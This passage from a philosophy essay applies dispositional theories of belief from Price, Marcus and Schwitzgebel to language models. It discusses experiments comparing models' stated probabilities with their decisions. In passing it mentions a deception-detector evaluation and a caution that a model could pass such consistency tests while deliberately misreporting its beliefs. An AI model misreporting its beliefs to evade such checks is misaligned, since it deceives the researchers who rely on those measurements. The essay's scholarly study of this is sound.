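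We are sure partly because we use these beliefs in thinking. Price borrows from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey the idea that coming to believe something adds it to one's stock of premises. Acting on a belief then means using one of these premises to decide what to do. Price asks why the definition should mention only this use, since people also use these premises to work out what else is true. Suppose a man says at two o'clock that a college quadrangle is square. Two minutes later he paces it out, finds one side three yards longer than another, and is not at all surprised. We would doubt that he had believed it was square, even though he had done nothing that depended on its shape.

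Price concludes that belief is a "multiform disposition", which shows itself in inference, surprise, hope and doubt as well as in action. It can even show itself in inaction, as he notes in *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis*. His view is close to Ryle's many-track account, except that Price gives more weight to private experience and restores assent, which Braithwaite had tried to do without.

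The case for assent comes from unconscious belief. A man may show nearly every sign of believing that his brother dislikes him and yet, when he considers the question, sincerely answer "No, of course not". He entertains the proposition and is disposed to act on it, so he meets both halves of Braithwaite's definition as fully as someone who would answer yes. Entertaining a proposition therefore does not distinguish conscious from unconscious belief. D. H. Mellor also argued this in "Conscious Belief" (1978). He agreed that beliefs dispose people to act, but held that conscious belief requires assent, which he explained as believing that one believes.

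### Whether producing a sentence is acting

If writing "the ice is thin" counts as acting as if the ice were thin, a chat model can easily meet the second half of the definition. Braithwaite wrote of "physical behaviour" and did not rely on speech, because that would have required a behaviourist account of what words mean. Peirce warned that the doctrine would be "completely volatilised" if talk counted as practice. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), however, counts verbal behaviour as action and concludes that language agents have beliefs on every viable dispositional theory that does not require conscious experience. Its main example is a program from 2023, set in a simulated village, whose stated goals included holding a Valentine's Day party. The program invited every resident, asked what they would like to do and worked their answers into the plan.

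Price draws a finer distinction, between expressing a belief and using it as a premise. Someone who says "It's going to rain" does the first, and someone who takes an umbrella does the second. Speech can also do the second, since we say that a man *talked as if* it were going to rain when he said something else, such as "You'll need an umbrella". By this standard, a chat model that writes "Your flight leaves from Gatwick" has only stated the proposition. If it then recommends a train to Gatwick and a hotel nearby, it is using the proposition as a premise, even though its output is still text. An agent that buys the train ticket also uses it as a premise, and does so in a way that Braithwaite would surely have recognised as action.

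This lets experimenters measure whether a model's choices fit its assertions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used sixteen prompts, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. They summarised a model's answers to some of the prompts as a single number, its apparent degree of belief, and used that number to predict its other answers. With the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of outcomes in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Less capable models were much less consistent.

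The strongest models therefore choose much as one would expect from the probabilities they state, at least in these areas. But they were only answering questions about hypothetical medical tests and bets, so the study is more direct evidence that they reason from what they assert, which is what Price asked for, than that they would act on it.

### What a model could entertain

The first half of the definition is harder to apply, because if entertaining a proposition means having it consciously in mind, we would have to know whether models are conscious. We can instead look for something with the same function, a way of considering a proposition without yet relying on it. Many models do this in their written reasoning. A model can write "Suppose the bridge is closed", work out that the journey would take an extra hour, find no evidence of a closure and plan the route over the bridge.

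Such reasoning also changes a model's later answers, as considering a question changes a person's. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason partway through a case, generated several independent continuations from that point, and compared the degrees of belief they inferred. They found that these shifted meaningfully as the model reasoned, though this does not show that anything is before the model's mind.

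A model that didn't entertain propositions, as this half of the definition requires, might still have beliefs, because people seem to believe things they have never entertained. O'Hear quotes Wittgenstein's remark that when he sat down on a chair he believed it would bear him, without thinking that it might collapse. We could require only that the believer be *able* to consider the proposition, but that would still exclude the fruit-eaters who had no concept of a vitamin. A model that can explain what vitamins do and say which foods contain them would seem to meet this weaker condition.

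### Prompts that call for pretence

A user can get a model to write as if almost anything were true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a described situation as an instruction to play a role. If a prompt begins "It is 1890", a model may write about travel as if nobody had invented the aeroplane. Braithwaite's definition, taken literally, implies that the model believes nobody has.

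A model can reasonably act differently when the prompt changes, because prompts also contain evidence. If it reads a notice that a train is cancelled, it should plan as if the train will not run. But an instruction to assume that the train is cancelled may produce the same plan. An experimenter can distinguish belief from assumption by adding a live departure board that shows the train leaving on time. A model that had believed the notice should now change its plan. A model that was only told to assume the cancellation can keep its plan, just as the lawyer keeps arguing that her client is innocent whatever she privately learns, but it should say that the train is running if the user asks.

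We could tell that the actor was pretending by considering what he would do with a different aim. This test works because he has aims of his own outside the theatre. A model under a prompt may have no aims except those the prompt gives it. Experimenters can still give it an urgent task in the middle of the game, for example by having the user of the 1890 prompt report chest pains. If the model drops the period manner and says to call an ambulance, it was pretending. If it recommends leeches, and would do so however the user phrased the question, the model under that prompt meets the behavioural half of the definition. The trained model does not, because it would give modern advice under most other prompts.

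### Shanahan and the pot of water

Responding to evidence is also central to Shanahan's doubts about chatbots' beliefs, which he first set out in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). The paper begins with the network alone, before anyone builds it into a chatbot. When asked which country is south of Rwanda, the network assigns a high probability to the word "Burundi". Shanahan argues that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. The network also assigns a high probability to "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

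Shanahan holds that to have beliefs about the world, a thing must be able to tell truth from falsehood, and so must be able to revise what it holds in light of evidence from the world. The bare network can't check its words against anything outside itself. It may contain knowledge, but so does an encyclopedia, and nobody thinks that an encyclopedia believes its entries. It at least makes sense to ask whether a simple chatbot has beliefs, because it does something, but Shanahan thinks it still falls short.

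Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that this claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, not about the hidden nature of models. The word fits best when someone finds something out and adjusts what they say and do. If I ask you whether the pot over there is full of water, you can go and look, but a simple chatbot cannot. On this view, vision and tools bring a system closer to such a case, and a real or simulated body brings it closest.

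The argument is strong against the bare network but weaker against a chatbot, whose users can tell it that the pot is empty. People also form many beliefs from testimony, as most do about Burundi. But the chatbot depends on its users for every observation and cannot check for itself when two of them disagree.

Tool-using agents can sometimes check what they say. Suppose a programmer asks an agent whether a program works. The agent says that it does, runs the tests, sees one fail, withdraws its answer and repairs the code. The program corresponds to the pot, and the agent has done what Shanahan asked for. To check a real pot, it would need a camera or a person to look for it. The agent usually keeps what it learns only in the conversation or a memory file, so it may repeat the mistake next week if it made no note. Some of its beliefs are therefore short-lived, but human beliefs can be too.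 Price points out that a driver may believe for only a second or two that there is water on the road ahead, before seeing that it is a mirage.

In 2022 Shanahan also urged caution about robots that run on language models, partly because the models had learned language from text and not by living among other speakers. Agents still learn most of their language from text. On Braithwaite's definition this does not count against their having beliefs, because the definition concerns what a believer is now disposed to do, not how it acquired that disposition.

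## Marcus on belief as a relation to a possible state of affairs

Braithwaite required a believer to have a proposition in mind and to be disposed to act as if it were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American philosopher best known for her work on the logic of necessity and possibility, dropped the first requirement and revised the second. In "Some Revisionary Proposals about Belief and Believing" (1990), she held that a subject x believes that S if and only if, under certain circumstances, x is disposed to act as if S obtained. S is a state of affairs, which may or may not be actual. The circumstances include both external ones and "agent-centered" ones, such as x's desires and needs.

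Suppose a woman believes there is cold water in the fridge. She will fetch it if she is thirsty and at home, but not if she also believes the water is contaminated. Marcus allowed for this in a 1995 restatement of her account by adding "other believings" to the circumstances, as Wilkinson notes in *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013).

### States of affairs

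A state of affairs is an arrangement of objects, properties and relations, such as a bone's lying in the yard. Its parts are the bone and the yard themselves, not words for them or pictures of them. The sentences "London is pretty" and "Londres est jolie" express the same state of affairs. Marcus also held that a state of affairs either obtains or does not, rather than being true or false as a sentence is.

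Yet we call beliefs true and false. Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, considers a dog that believes it is dangerous to walk on thin ice. The dog is disposed to keep off the ice and to bark at anyone who steps onto it. Neither disposition is true or false, and Richard argues that the two together aren't either. He compares them to the rings of a tree, which are neither true nor false but indicate that the tree is a certain age. What the rings indicate can be true, in the modest sense that a sentence expressing it would be true. In the same way, the dog's dispositions relate it to a state of affairs, and its belief is true if that state of affairs obtains.

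### Belief without language

Marcus opposed what she called language-centred accounts, on which to believe something is to assent to a sentence, aloud or inwardly. She imagined a man, Jean, and his dog, Fido, stranded in a desert. Both are thirsty, and both hurry towards a mirage. Marcus asked how anyone could justify denying that Fido believes there is something drinkable ahead. She was more careful about whether Fido believes there is *water* ahead, which she thought depends partly on whether dogs can tell water from other liquids roughly as well as we can.

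On this view, we need language to say precisely what someone believes, and some beliefs, such as those about the distant future, may be open only to language users. But animals and infants can have beliefs without language. Olsson (2015), in *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, suspects Marcus of "overkill" here, because either half of her theory would be enough to let a dog have beliefs. A dog can have dispositions to act, and it can stand in relations to things that are not linguistic.

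Marcus treated a speaker's sincere assent as one sign of belief that other signs can outweigh. If a person had to put a belief into words in order to have it, she argued, nobody could discover what they believed and then report it. Wilkinson adds that saying something carries less risk than acting on it. A man risks nothing himself by saying that the bridge over a ravine is safe, but he risks a great deal by walking across it. If he needs to cross but won't, he reveals his doubt, as Ryle's nervous skater did.

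Marcus called an agent perfectly rational if all the signs of the agent's beliefs, in speech and other conduct, cohere with one another. This differs from logical consistency, because someone who says she loves her partner but treats him badly is irrational in Marcus's sense even if she has made no mistake in logic.

### Pierre and the impossible

Marcus's most disputed claim is that nobody can believe something impossible. She first defended it in 1981, in response to a puzzle by Saul Kripke. In the puzzle, Pierre grows up in France, reads about a city called Londres, and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". He then moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English from his neighbours, and sincerely says "London is not pretty". He never realises that the two names refer to the same city.

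The puzzle arises if we assume that the meaning of a name is just the thing it names, and that people believe whatever they sincerely and reflectively assent to. Pierre would assent to "Londres is pretty and London is not", so these assumptions imply that he believes a contradiction, even though he has reasoned faultlessly. Marcus kept the assumption about names and restricted the one about assent, so that assent shows belief only if what the speaker assents to is possible.

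Her best argument for the restriction, as Richard reconstructs it, starts from her account of belief:

1. To believe that S is to be disposed to act as if S obtained.
2. Someone who was really disposed to act as if an impossible state of affairs obtained would behave incoherently, because acting in that way could not serve any of his ends.
3. Pierre does not behave incoherently, and nor does a student who wrongly claims to have found a counterexample to a theorem.
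4. So Pierre and the student do not believe the impossible things that they assent to.

Richard rejects the second premise with the counterexample of a dog, which cannot have been misled by words. In Aesop's fable, a dog carrying meat across a stream snaps at the reflection and loses its meal. In Richard's version, the dog puts its meat down on the plank, planning to grab the piece it sees in the water and then carry off both. There is only one piece of meat, so the dog's plan, and the belief that goes with it, is that it will leave this meat here, fetch the same meat from over there, and end up with the two together. That is impossible, but the dog's behaviour makes sense.

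It makes sense because the dog is in touch with the meat by both taste and sight. Richard calls such connections "epistemic liaisons" and argues that behaviour depends on them as well as on the state of affairs believed. Pierre has two liaisons with London, so he could sensibly book a holiday in Londres to get away from London, and he would then be acting as if an impossible state of affairs obtained. Marcus conceded something close to this at the end of her 1990 paper. She allowed that assenting to a sentence that describes an impossible state of affairs does dispose a person to act as if it obtained, and recommended that we *revise* our concept of belief so that such assent doesn't count as belief.

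Marcus also had less direct arguments. One was that if she learned that two names belonged to the same thing, she would say she had been mistaken in thinking she ever believed they named different things, not that she had given up a false belief. Olsson replies that many people would say the opposite. Marcus also drew a parallel with knowledge, arguing that just as we can know only what is actual, we can believe only what is possible. Olsson finds the parallel elegant but points out that its elegance is weak evidence that it is true.

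Olsson's more serious complaint is that Marcus's solution leaves most of the puzzle in place. Marcus let Pierre believe that London is pretty and also believe that it is not, and denied only that he believes both in a single thought. But it is almost as strange for a faultless reasoner to have two beliefs that logic prevents from both being true. Olsson suggests a stronger principle, that everything a person believes must be jointly possible. If we use this principle to read beliefs off assent, however, the result depends awkwardly on which of Pierre's sentences we consider first. If we start with the French one, we credit him with believing that London is pretty and must then deny that he believes it is not, and if we start with the English one, we do the reverse. Olsson takes this to show that no simple rule connects assent to belief. Richard's approach seems better because it explains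 what Pierre does with each name without denying him either belief.

Richard's amendment matters for language models because a chat model's contact with London is almost entirely through words. Suppose a model calls the city pretty when users write "Londres" and ugly when they write "London". We need to know which name a user has written to predict the model's answer. Pierre has an excuse for his conflicting views, since he doesn't realise that the two names refer to the same city. The model lacks that excuse if it also tells anyone who asks that "Londres" is French for "London". Its behaviour would then be incoherent in Marcus's wide sense, and it would be doubtful whether it had any opinion about the city's looks.

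### Acceptance as a further layer

Engel (1999), in *Dispositional Belief, Assent, and Acceptance*, agrees with Marcus that belief is a disposition and differs from assent, but thinks she left out acceptance, the attitude a defence lawyer takes towards her client's innocence. In an earlier paper, *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting* (1998), Engel argues that belief is involuntary, responds to evidence, comes in degrees and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance is voluntary, aims at success, is all or nothing, and can lapse when the context changes.

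One of Engel's examples comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A woman who wants to build a house gets several estimates from plumbers and carpenters, and accepts the highest ones when working out whether she can afford to start. She would reason differently if someone offered her a bet on the final cost. When she tells her bank that the house will cost the higher sum, she is neither lying nor reporting what she believes. Yet she is disposed to act on that figure while she is planning, so Engel treats acceptances as a further layer of dispositions rather than as mere talk.

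Engel also describes a reader who learns from an expert on Taoism that "you cannot get a shi without having a cheng". She trusts the expert and assents, but has no idea what a shi is. Engel says she holds the sentence true without believing the proposition it expresses. Marcus's theory can accommodate this case, because the sentence's being true is itself a state of affairs, and the reader is disposed to act as if that state of affairs obtains, for example by giving the sentence as an answer in an exam.

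### Delusions as a test

People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Porcher (2015) traces doubts about whether delusions are full beliefs to psychiatric textbooks of the 1910s. Some patients are strikingly calm about the supposed replacement. One, known as DS, said of the supposed impostor, "He's a nice guy, doctor, but he's not my father", and showed little concern about where his real father was. Another, "Fred", once urged his wife, "Wilma", to come with him to report Wilma's disappearance, but most of the time he was happy with the woman he took to be her double, and courted her.

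Most philosophers in this debate assume that the patient has an inner representation with the content "an impostor has replaced my father", and ask what role it plays. Gregory Currie argues that it is an imagining which the patient mistakes for a belief. Andy Egan places it between imagining and belief and calls it a "bimagination". Wilkinson uses Marcus's theory to reject the question of what role it plays. He argues that we should ask instead how the patient takes the world to be. On this view, if DS does not act like someone whose father is missing, he does not believe that his father is missing, and no other inner state has to take the belief's place. A delusion can go against the evidence and still be a belief, though a bad one.

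On this approach, some patients believe their delusions and others don't, which seems right. Those who hold that delusions are beliefs point out that the Capgras delusion leads to violence against the supposed impostor in 18% of cases. A patient who attacks the supposed impostor, or frantically begs the police to find his real father, plainly believes what he says.

Patients like Fred are harder to classify. Wilkinson holds that deeds are better evidence than words partly because nobody can perform a single action whose success depends on the same thing being both true and false. But Fred's deeds conflict with each other over time, so trusting them does not settle what he believes. DS's calm is not decisive either, since, as Wilkinson acknowledges, a man who did not love his father might be just as calm. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti adds that many ordinary beliefs, including religious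 ones, also fail to guide action fully. Marcus would have been willing to say that some of those are not beliefs either.

### A believer with little except language

Fido can run towards the water but cannot say that it is there, and a chat model has the opposite limitation. Marcus wanted to check people's assent against the rest of their conduct. With a chat model, the nearest substitute is to check its statements against its plans, using Price's distinction between stating a proposition and using it as a premise.

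If a model says that a bridge is unsafe and then plans a walk across it, the plan is evidence that the model doesn't believe what it said, much as crossing the bridge would be for a person. The model risks nothing, but its plan, like the person's crossing, will succeed only if the bridge holds. On Marcus's view, an action is evidence of belief because its success depends on a state of affairs in this way. So a model's assent can also count as evidence, provided that its advice and choices fit what it assents to. Several recent experiments test whether they do.

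*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (2025) introduced a test made of paired questions. One question asks for the model's opinion, its values or its grasp of a theory, and the other asks what it would do in a matching situation. Mismatches between the two answers were common across models and subjects, and the effects of training a model on only one kind of question did not reliably carry over to the other. If a single belief produced both answers, one would expect a change in that belief to alter both.

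In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) gave 24 leading models a questionnaire about how altruistic they were, then made them choose between an altruistic option and an alternative. The models rated themselves at 77.5% on average but made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time, and three-quarters of them overestimated their altruism. This resembles the mistakes Marcus thought people could make about their own dispositions. The result is less informative about whether models' choices fit what they say about the world.

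In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients in four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They asked the model how likely it was that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, so that the first answer could not influence the second, they asked it to diagnose the patient or decline to. They used 200 cases per task, repeated five times, with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5.

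If a model's stated probability sums up everything it is relying on, its decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill once that probability is known. In all sixteen combinations of task and model, the decision did help, so it carried information that the stated probability left out, as Marcus would have expected of people. But the effect was mostly small. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. The models' choices also mostly moved in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose, with the clear exception of Llama on fever. Yamin and colleagues caution that a model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting what it believes.

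The match is closer in newer models. Smolin and Wilder used sixteen prompts that mixed questions about likelihood with decisions. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models often needed more confidence to take an action described as a bet than to take an equivalent action described in other terms, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model.

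Language agents, which act as well as produce text, complicate Marcus's preference for deeds over words. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents moving around simple grid worlds described in text. They estimated the agents' beliefs about their surroundings partly from the agents' reports and partly from their internal activity. They found that the agents often had the relevant information more reliably than their behaviour showed, and concluded that some failures come from how the agents turn information into action.

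Suppose such an agent reports that the exit is to the north, has the goal of reaching it, and walks south. If a person did this, we would suspect that he did not believe his own report, because we assume that adults can walk in the direction they mean to. We cannot assume this of the agent, which may be bad at navigating. Until we know how well it navigates, its report may be better evidence than its movements of where it believes the exit is.

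## Schwitzgebel on belief as matching a stereotype

Braithwaite and Marcus each used a single formula for every belief, acting as if something were so. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, returned to Ryle's open-ended list of dispositions and gave a new explanation of what makes them belong to the same belief. He proposed that they are the ones people are apt to associate with that belief, and that someone has the belief if she fits the cluster well enough.

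### Tigers and tempers

For Schwitzgebel, a stereotype is a cluster of properties that we are apt to associate with a thing or kind of thing. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, tigers are stereotypically striped and four-legged, though a white or three-legged animal may still be a tiger. Stereotypes can also be inaccurate, as ours would be if we pictured tigers living in African jungles.

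A stereotype is dispositional if the properties in it are dispositions. The stereotype for being hot-tempered includes tendencies to respond angrily to minor provocations, to cool off slowly after a fight and to get frustrated quickly. An animal can be a tiger without looking much like one, but being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting the stereotype. Schwitzgebel's central claim is that believing P is likewise nothing more than matching the dispositional stereotype for believing P "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects".

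The words "apt to" matter because people don't keep a list of these dispositions in mind. Probably no one has ever considered what it would be like to believe that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, but we can work out at once that such a person would be surprised to see Ed knock down ten pins with it. Some dispositions are central to a stereotype, so nearly everyone would agree on them, and others are marginal. The description "she believes it" fits a person better the more of these dispositions she has and the more central they are. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even a feeling of inner assent is not enough, since people sometimes assent to sentences they do not understand.

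How closely someone must match the stereotype to count as believing depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but is unsure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, we may say that she believes it. In a conversation about who settled America, we probably would not. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, but the best short description of it differs. When someone matches part of a stereotype but clearly fails to match another part, Schwitzgebel often prefers to say that they are in between believing and not believing.

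### Beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of the dispositions that go with it are behavioural. The believer will say there is beer if asked, go to the fridge if she wants a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. Others are phenomenal, or dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as saying "there's beer in my fridge" silently to herself or feeling surprised if she opens the door and finds none. A third group, which he calls cognitive, are dispositions to enter mental states that are not wholly experiential. She will be ready to conclude that there is beer in the house, and may acquire new desires or habits that fit the belief. Some dispositions combine these types, such as the tendency to search anxiously behind the milk when the beer seems to have run out.

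Schwitzgebel's inclusion of experience in the stereotype helps him answer a case that Galen Strawson devised against behavioural theories. Strawson's "weather watchers" have beliefs and desires about the weather but are unable by nature to act on them. A traditional dispositionalist apparently must deny that they believe anything. Schwitzgebel can say that they have the phenomenal and cognitive dispositions of someone who expects rain, and that their incapacity excuses the missing behaviour.

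### All else being equal

Schwitzgebel's theory relies heavily on excuses for not acting as a belief's stereotype would predict. Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy, so he offers none to a thirsty guest and may even deny having any. This does not make it less true that he believes it is there. Schwitzgebel therefore says that the dispositions in a stereotype hold only *ceteris paribus*, or all else being equal. Joe will agree that there is beer if he hears the question, understands the language, has not decided to lie, is able to speak, and so on. Nobody could finish this list, but scientists accept the same looseness when they say that rivers erode the outer bank at a bend, which does not happen if the river has frozen or the bank is too hard.

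A failure to fit the stereotype does not count against a belief if circumstances fully excuse it. If speaking would set off a bomb, or if Joe has blacked out, his silence is no evidence that he thinks the fridge is empty. If he understands the question, has no reason to lie and still says there is no beer, he has no excuse, and we conclude that he does not realise it is there. Other cases are unclear, such as when Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but thinks that Budweiser is not a type of beer.

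One difference between these cases is whether we expect further failures to match the stereotype. If someone defused the bomb, Joe would go back to acting as if he believed there was beer in his fridge, and he may have been thinking about the beer all along. If he denied it without an excuse, we would expect further failures, such as his buying more beer on the way home. Schwitzgebel considers making this an official rule but relies on practised judgment instead. He admits that the rule would add little, because we always allow exceptions to a generalisation when they do not threaten it as a whole.

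Owens (2014), in a doctoral thesis that defends a similar theory of belief, argues that stereotypes cannot play this role. Suppose that a stereotype contains only what we would expect of a believer about whom we know nothing else. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge then contains plenty, but the one for believing that Jill is single contains very little, because we cannot say how a typical believer would behave when Jill comes to dinner until we know who he is. If a young man asks Jill out and gets his hopes up when she returns his call, this seems to be evidence that he thinks she is single, but it would not count because these dispositions are not in the stereotype. Now suppose that the stereotype contains everything a believer might do, given any combination of other beliefs and desires. The young man's hopes then count, but so does Joe's lie. A miser who hides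 his beer is doing what we would expect of a miser who believes he has some, so he needs no excuse.

Schwitzgebel later moved towards the fuller kind of stereotype. His example in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this might wear a pair to repel an unwanted suitor, and Schwitzgebel counts that disposition as part of having the belief. He still has to excuse departures from the stereotype caused by blackouts and paralysis, but fewer of those caused by unusual desires.

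A drawback of Schwitzgebel's account is that a stereotype becomes enormous, and the parts of it we should expect to see depend on the rest of the believer's mind. Owens concludes that we cannot say what it is to have one belief in isolation, only what it is to have a whole profile of dispositions. That seems to give up too much. Joe's lie and a generous host's offer have something in common, since each is a sensible way for the man to get what he wants if there is beer in the fridge. But this explanation is close to Braithwaite's formula, so the stereotype seems to largely keep the idea of acting as if P were true and add thoughts and feelings to it.

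### What Schwitzgebel keeps from Ryle

Schwitzgebel calls Ryle the first advocate of his own kind of view, though a wavering one. He cites the thin-ice passage, which mixes all three kinds of disposition. He keeps Ryle's account of belief as a many-track disposition and his comparison of belief with character. Like Ryle, he looks for no further fact behind the dispositions. He thinks that once we know all of someone's relevant dispositions, it is a mistake to keep asking what she *really* believes.

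Schwitzgebel adds the idea of a stereotype, which includes central and peripheral dispositions and so indicates, at least roughly, which ones are enough for a belief. Ryle's "propositional hook" does not. The rescue diver who no longer shudders at thin ice lacks one peripheral disposition, whereas the wooden warning sign lacks nearly all the dispositions in the stereotype.

Schwitzgebel also puts experience on an equal footing with behaviour. Ryle tended to play it down, and most later dispositionalists mentioned it apologetically, promising to analyse it away in the end. Schwitzgebel makes no such promise, because he is not trying to translate talk about minds into talk about something else. (Critics ask whether a stereotype for *believing* can then explain belief without circularity.)

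Schwitzgebel also drops Ryle's claim that when we ascribe beliefs we are mostly issuing inference-tickets. He takes facts about dispositions to be the fundamental facts about belief, and he finds it plausible that each disposition has an inner basis that causes its manifestations.

### Other attitudes and personality traits

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, extended the theory to wanting, fearing, loving, resenting and every other attitude. His motto is that to have an attitude is, at root, "to live a certain way". Someone who values her marriage will say so, but will also give time ungrudgingly to working through tensions and react with alarm if her husband's feelings seem to change. Some attitudes require more than the right dispositions. Knowing something, for example, also requires that it be true.

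The extension helps explain why attitudes of supposedly different kinds can be hard to tell apart. Schwitzgebel had a nineteen-year-old neighbour he calls Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck and said he could not afford a four-year university. If Ethan generally lived that way, we could say that he wanted the truck more than the education, that he valued it more, or that he believed it was more important. On Schwitzgebel's theory, these three descriptions correspond to stereotypes that largely overlap but differ slightly in which dispositions are central, although philosophers usually treat wanting and believing as very different states. Similarly, a person who believes that there are eight planets nearly fits the stereotype for believing that there are fewer than nine, and we need not ask which of the two beliefs she has stored.

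Schwitzgebel had compared beliefs to personality traits such as a hot temper from the start, and he relied on the comparison more heavily in this paper. To be extraverted, he thinks, is just to enjoy parties, talk a lot, take the lead in company and so on. Some attitudes seem to lie on the border between belief and personality trait. For example, a man who believes that he is God's gift to women may never think it in those words, but he expects women to welcome his advances, and when they do not, he explains the rejection away or quickly forgets it.

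The comparison suits some beliefs better than others. One reader of Schwitzgebel's blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) doubted that the theory could handle a belief such as "I am a loser", because the same behaviour goes with many other beliefs. Schwitzgebel replied that the stereotype is murky and ought to be. It might include having low ambitions, being unsurprised at losing yet again and regarding insults as deserved. He said that believing one is a loser is more like having a personality trait than like storing a piece of information, such as that Sacramento is the capital of California. The contrast is awkward for him, because people have beliefs about Sacramento too, and a memory store is a more natural picture of those beliefs. Many of the questions people ask language models are about facts of this kind.

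### Why we care what people believe

In his later work, Schwitzgebel argues openly about what the word "belief" *should* mean. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2021) opposes intellectualism, the view that sincerely endorsing a proposition is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. A 2017 draft of the chapter describes Daniel, a graduate student who says with passion that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as lawyers and professors. But Daniel condescends to the man who clears his table, and defers without thinking to doctors and managers. On a plane, he might feel that something was wrong if a labourer had the seat with extra legroom and an engineer had a cramped middle seat.

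Schwitzgebel thinks the facts about Daniel don't settle whether to call him a believer, since ordinary usage supports both answers. We therefore have to choose, as we do when we decide how to apply the word "person" to a hypothetical conscious robot. Because "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, he would reserve it for the most important thing it could plausibly name, which he thinks is how someone lives in general. He would use "judgment" for what they endorse on reflection. He adds that this usage makes it harder for people like Daniel to think too well of themselves.

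Schwitzgebel acknowledges a drawback to his proposal. If someone asks Daniel whether he believes that the poor deserve equal respect, "kind of" would be a misleading answer, because the questioner usually wants to know his opinion. We attribute beliefs both to report people's opinions and to predict their behavior, and in Daniel's case no single usage serves both purposes well. The argument also depends on accepting Schwitzgebel's view of what matters most. And it does little by itself to refute representationalism, since a representationalist can also require that a belief guide conduct.

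In the paper on robots, Schwitzgebel uses the same kind of argument against theories that require a particular inner structure. Suppose Trina and Jordan would act, think and feel alike about plaid dungarees, but Jordan's inner workings are different. We could say Trina *believes* they are hideous and Jordan merely *schmelieves* it. But we would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan share, because that is what we need to know when choosing a birthday present for either of them. Schwitzgebel thinks that word should be "believe".

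### Superficialism

In the blog post *Superficialism about Belief* (2020), Schwitzgebel calls himself a superficialist about belief, which means he thinks that whether someone believes something depends entirely on surface facts. A superficialist about cats might say that a robot that looks and acts enough like a cat is a cat, whatever its insides are made of. For belief, Schwitzgebel counts both behaviour and conscious experience as part of the surface. He also includes cognitive dispositions, but he thinks these are ultimately definable in terms of behaviour and experience. He excludes brain states and low-level mental architecture.

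A superficialist can still think that people have inner representations and that these explain their actions. She denies only that believing consists in having them. Behaviourists are superficialists who count only outward behaviour, while a superficialist who counts only what people would sincerely endorse is an intellectualist.

Schwitzgebel's position has hardened over the years. In 2002 he offered his account as a supplement to representational theories, and wrote that asking which was the real truth about belief was like asking whether an ace is really the highest card, whatever the game. By the time of *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) he was calling the two theories competitors, and his *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* openly sides with dispositionalism. In 2002 he also allowed others to identify a belief with the inner basis of the dispositions,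 as long as the two always went together. His later definition of superficialism is stricter, because it requires that surface facts make it true that the person believes, not just that they always accompany the belief.

### Whether belief becomes a matter of opinion

A stereotype consists of what people associate with a belief, and Schwitzgebel by default goes by the opinion of his well-educated English-speaking peers, or of a narrower group for specialised terms. He accepted in 2002 that people with different stereotypes might disagree about whether the same woman believes something, and that each might be right by their own stereotype. He thinks this is fairly harmless, because her dispositions are the same however people describe her. Two people can likewise disagree about whether a man is tall while agreeing that his height is 180 centimetres.

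Mistakes in the stereotype are a more serious problem. Schwitzgebel allows that a stereotype can include properties that are not in fact typical, such as a lack of verbal wit in fashion models. Witty models are still models, because being a model does not depend on fitting the stereotype, but on his account believing does. Suppose most people assume that anyone who believes in ghosts will sleep badly in a castle. A woman who is convinced that ghosts exist but sleeps soundly in castles would then be slightly less of a believer than her equally convinced sister who sleeps badly in them. She would also become more of a believer if people dropped that assumption, even if nothing about her had changed.

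Schwitzgebel could reply that sleeping badly is marginal, so it hardly affects whether she believes. A better reply starts from his view that we talk about belief because it conveniently groups dispositions that tend to occur together. If many convinced people sleep soundly, the stereotype groups dispositions badly, and we have a reason to change it. He accepts that science can revise stereotypes, as research on sexism has changed the popular idea of what a sexist is like. In 2022 he also allowed that scientists might construct them outright. Popular opinion then determines only roughly which pattern the word "belief" names, and facts about which dispositions occur together can show that a stereotype is poor. This makes the theory more plausible, but it depends less on ordinary opinion the more weight it gives those facts.

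### The right stereotype for a machine

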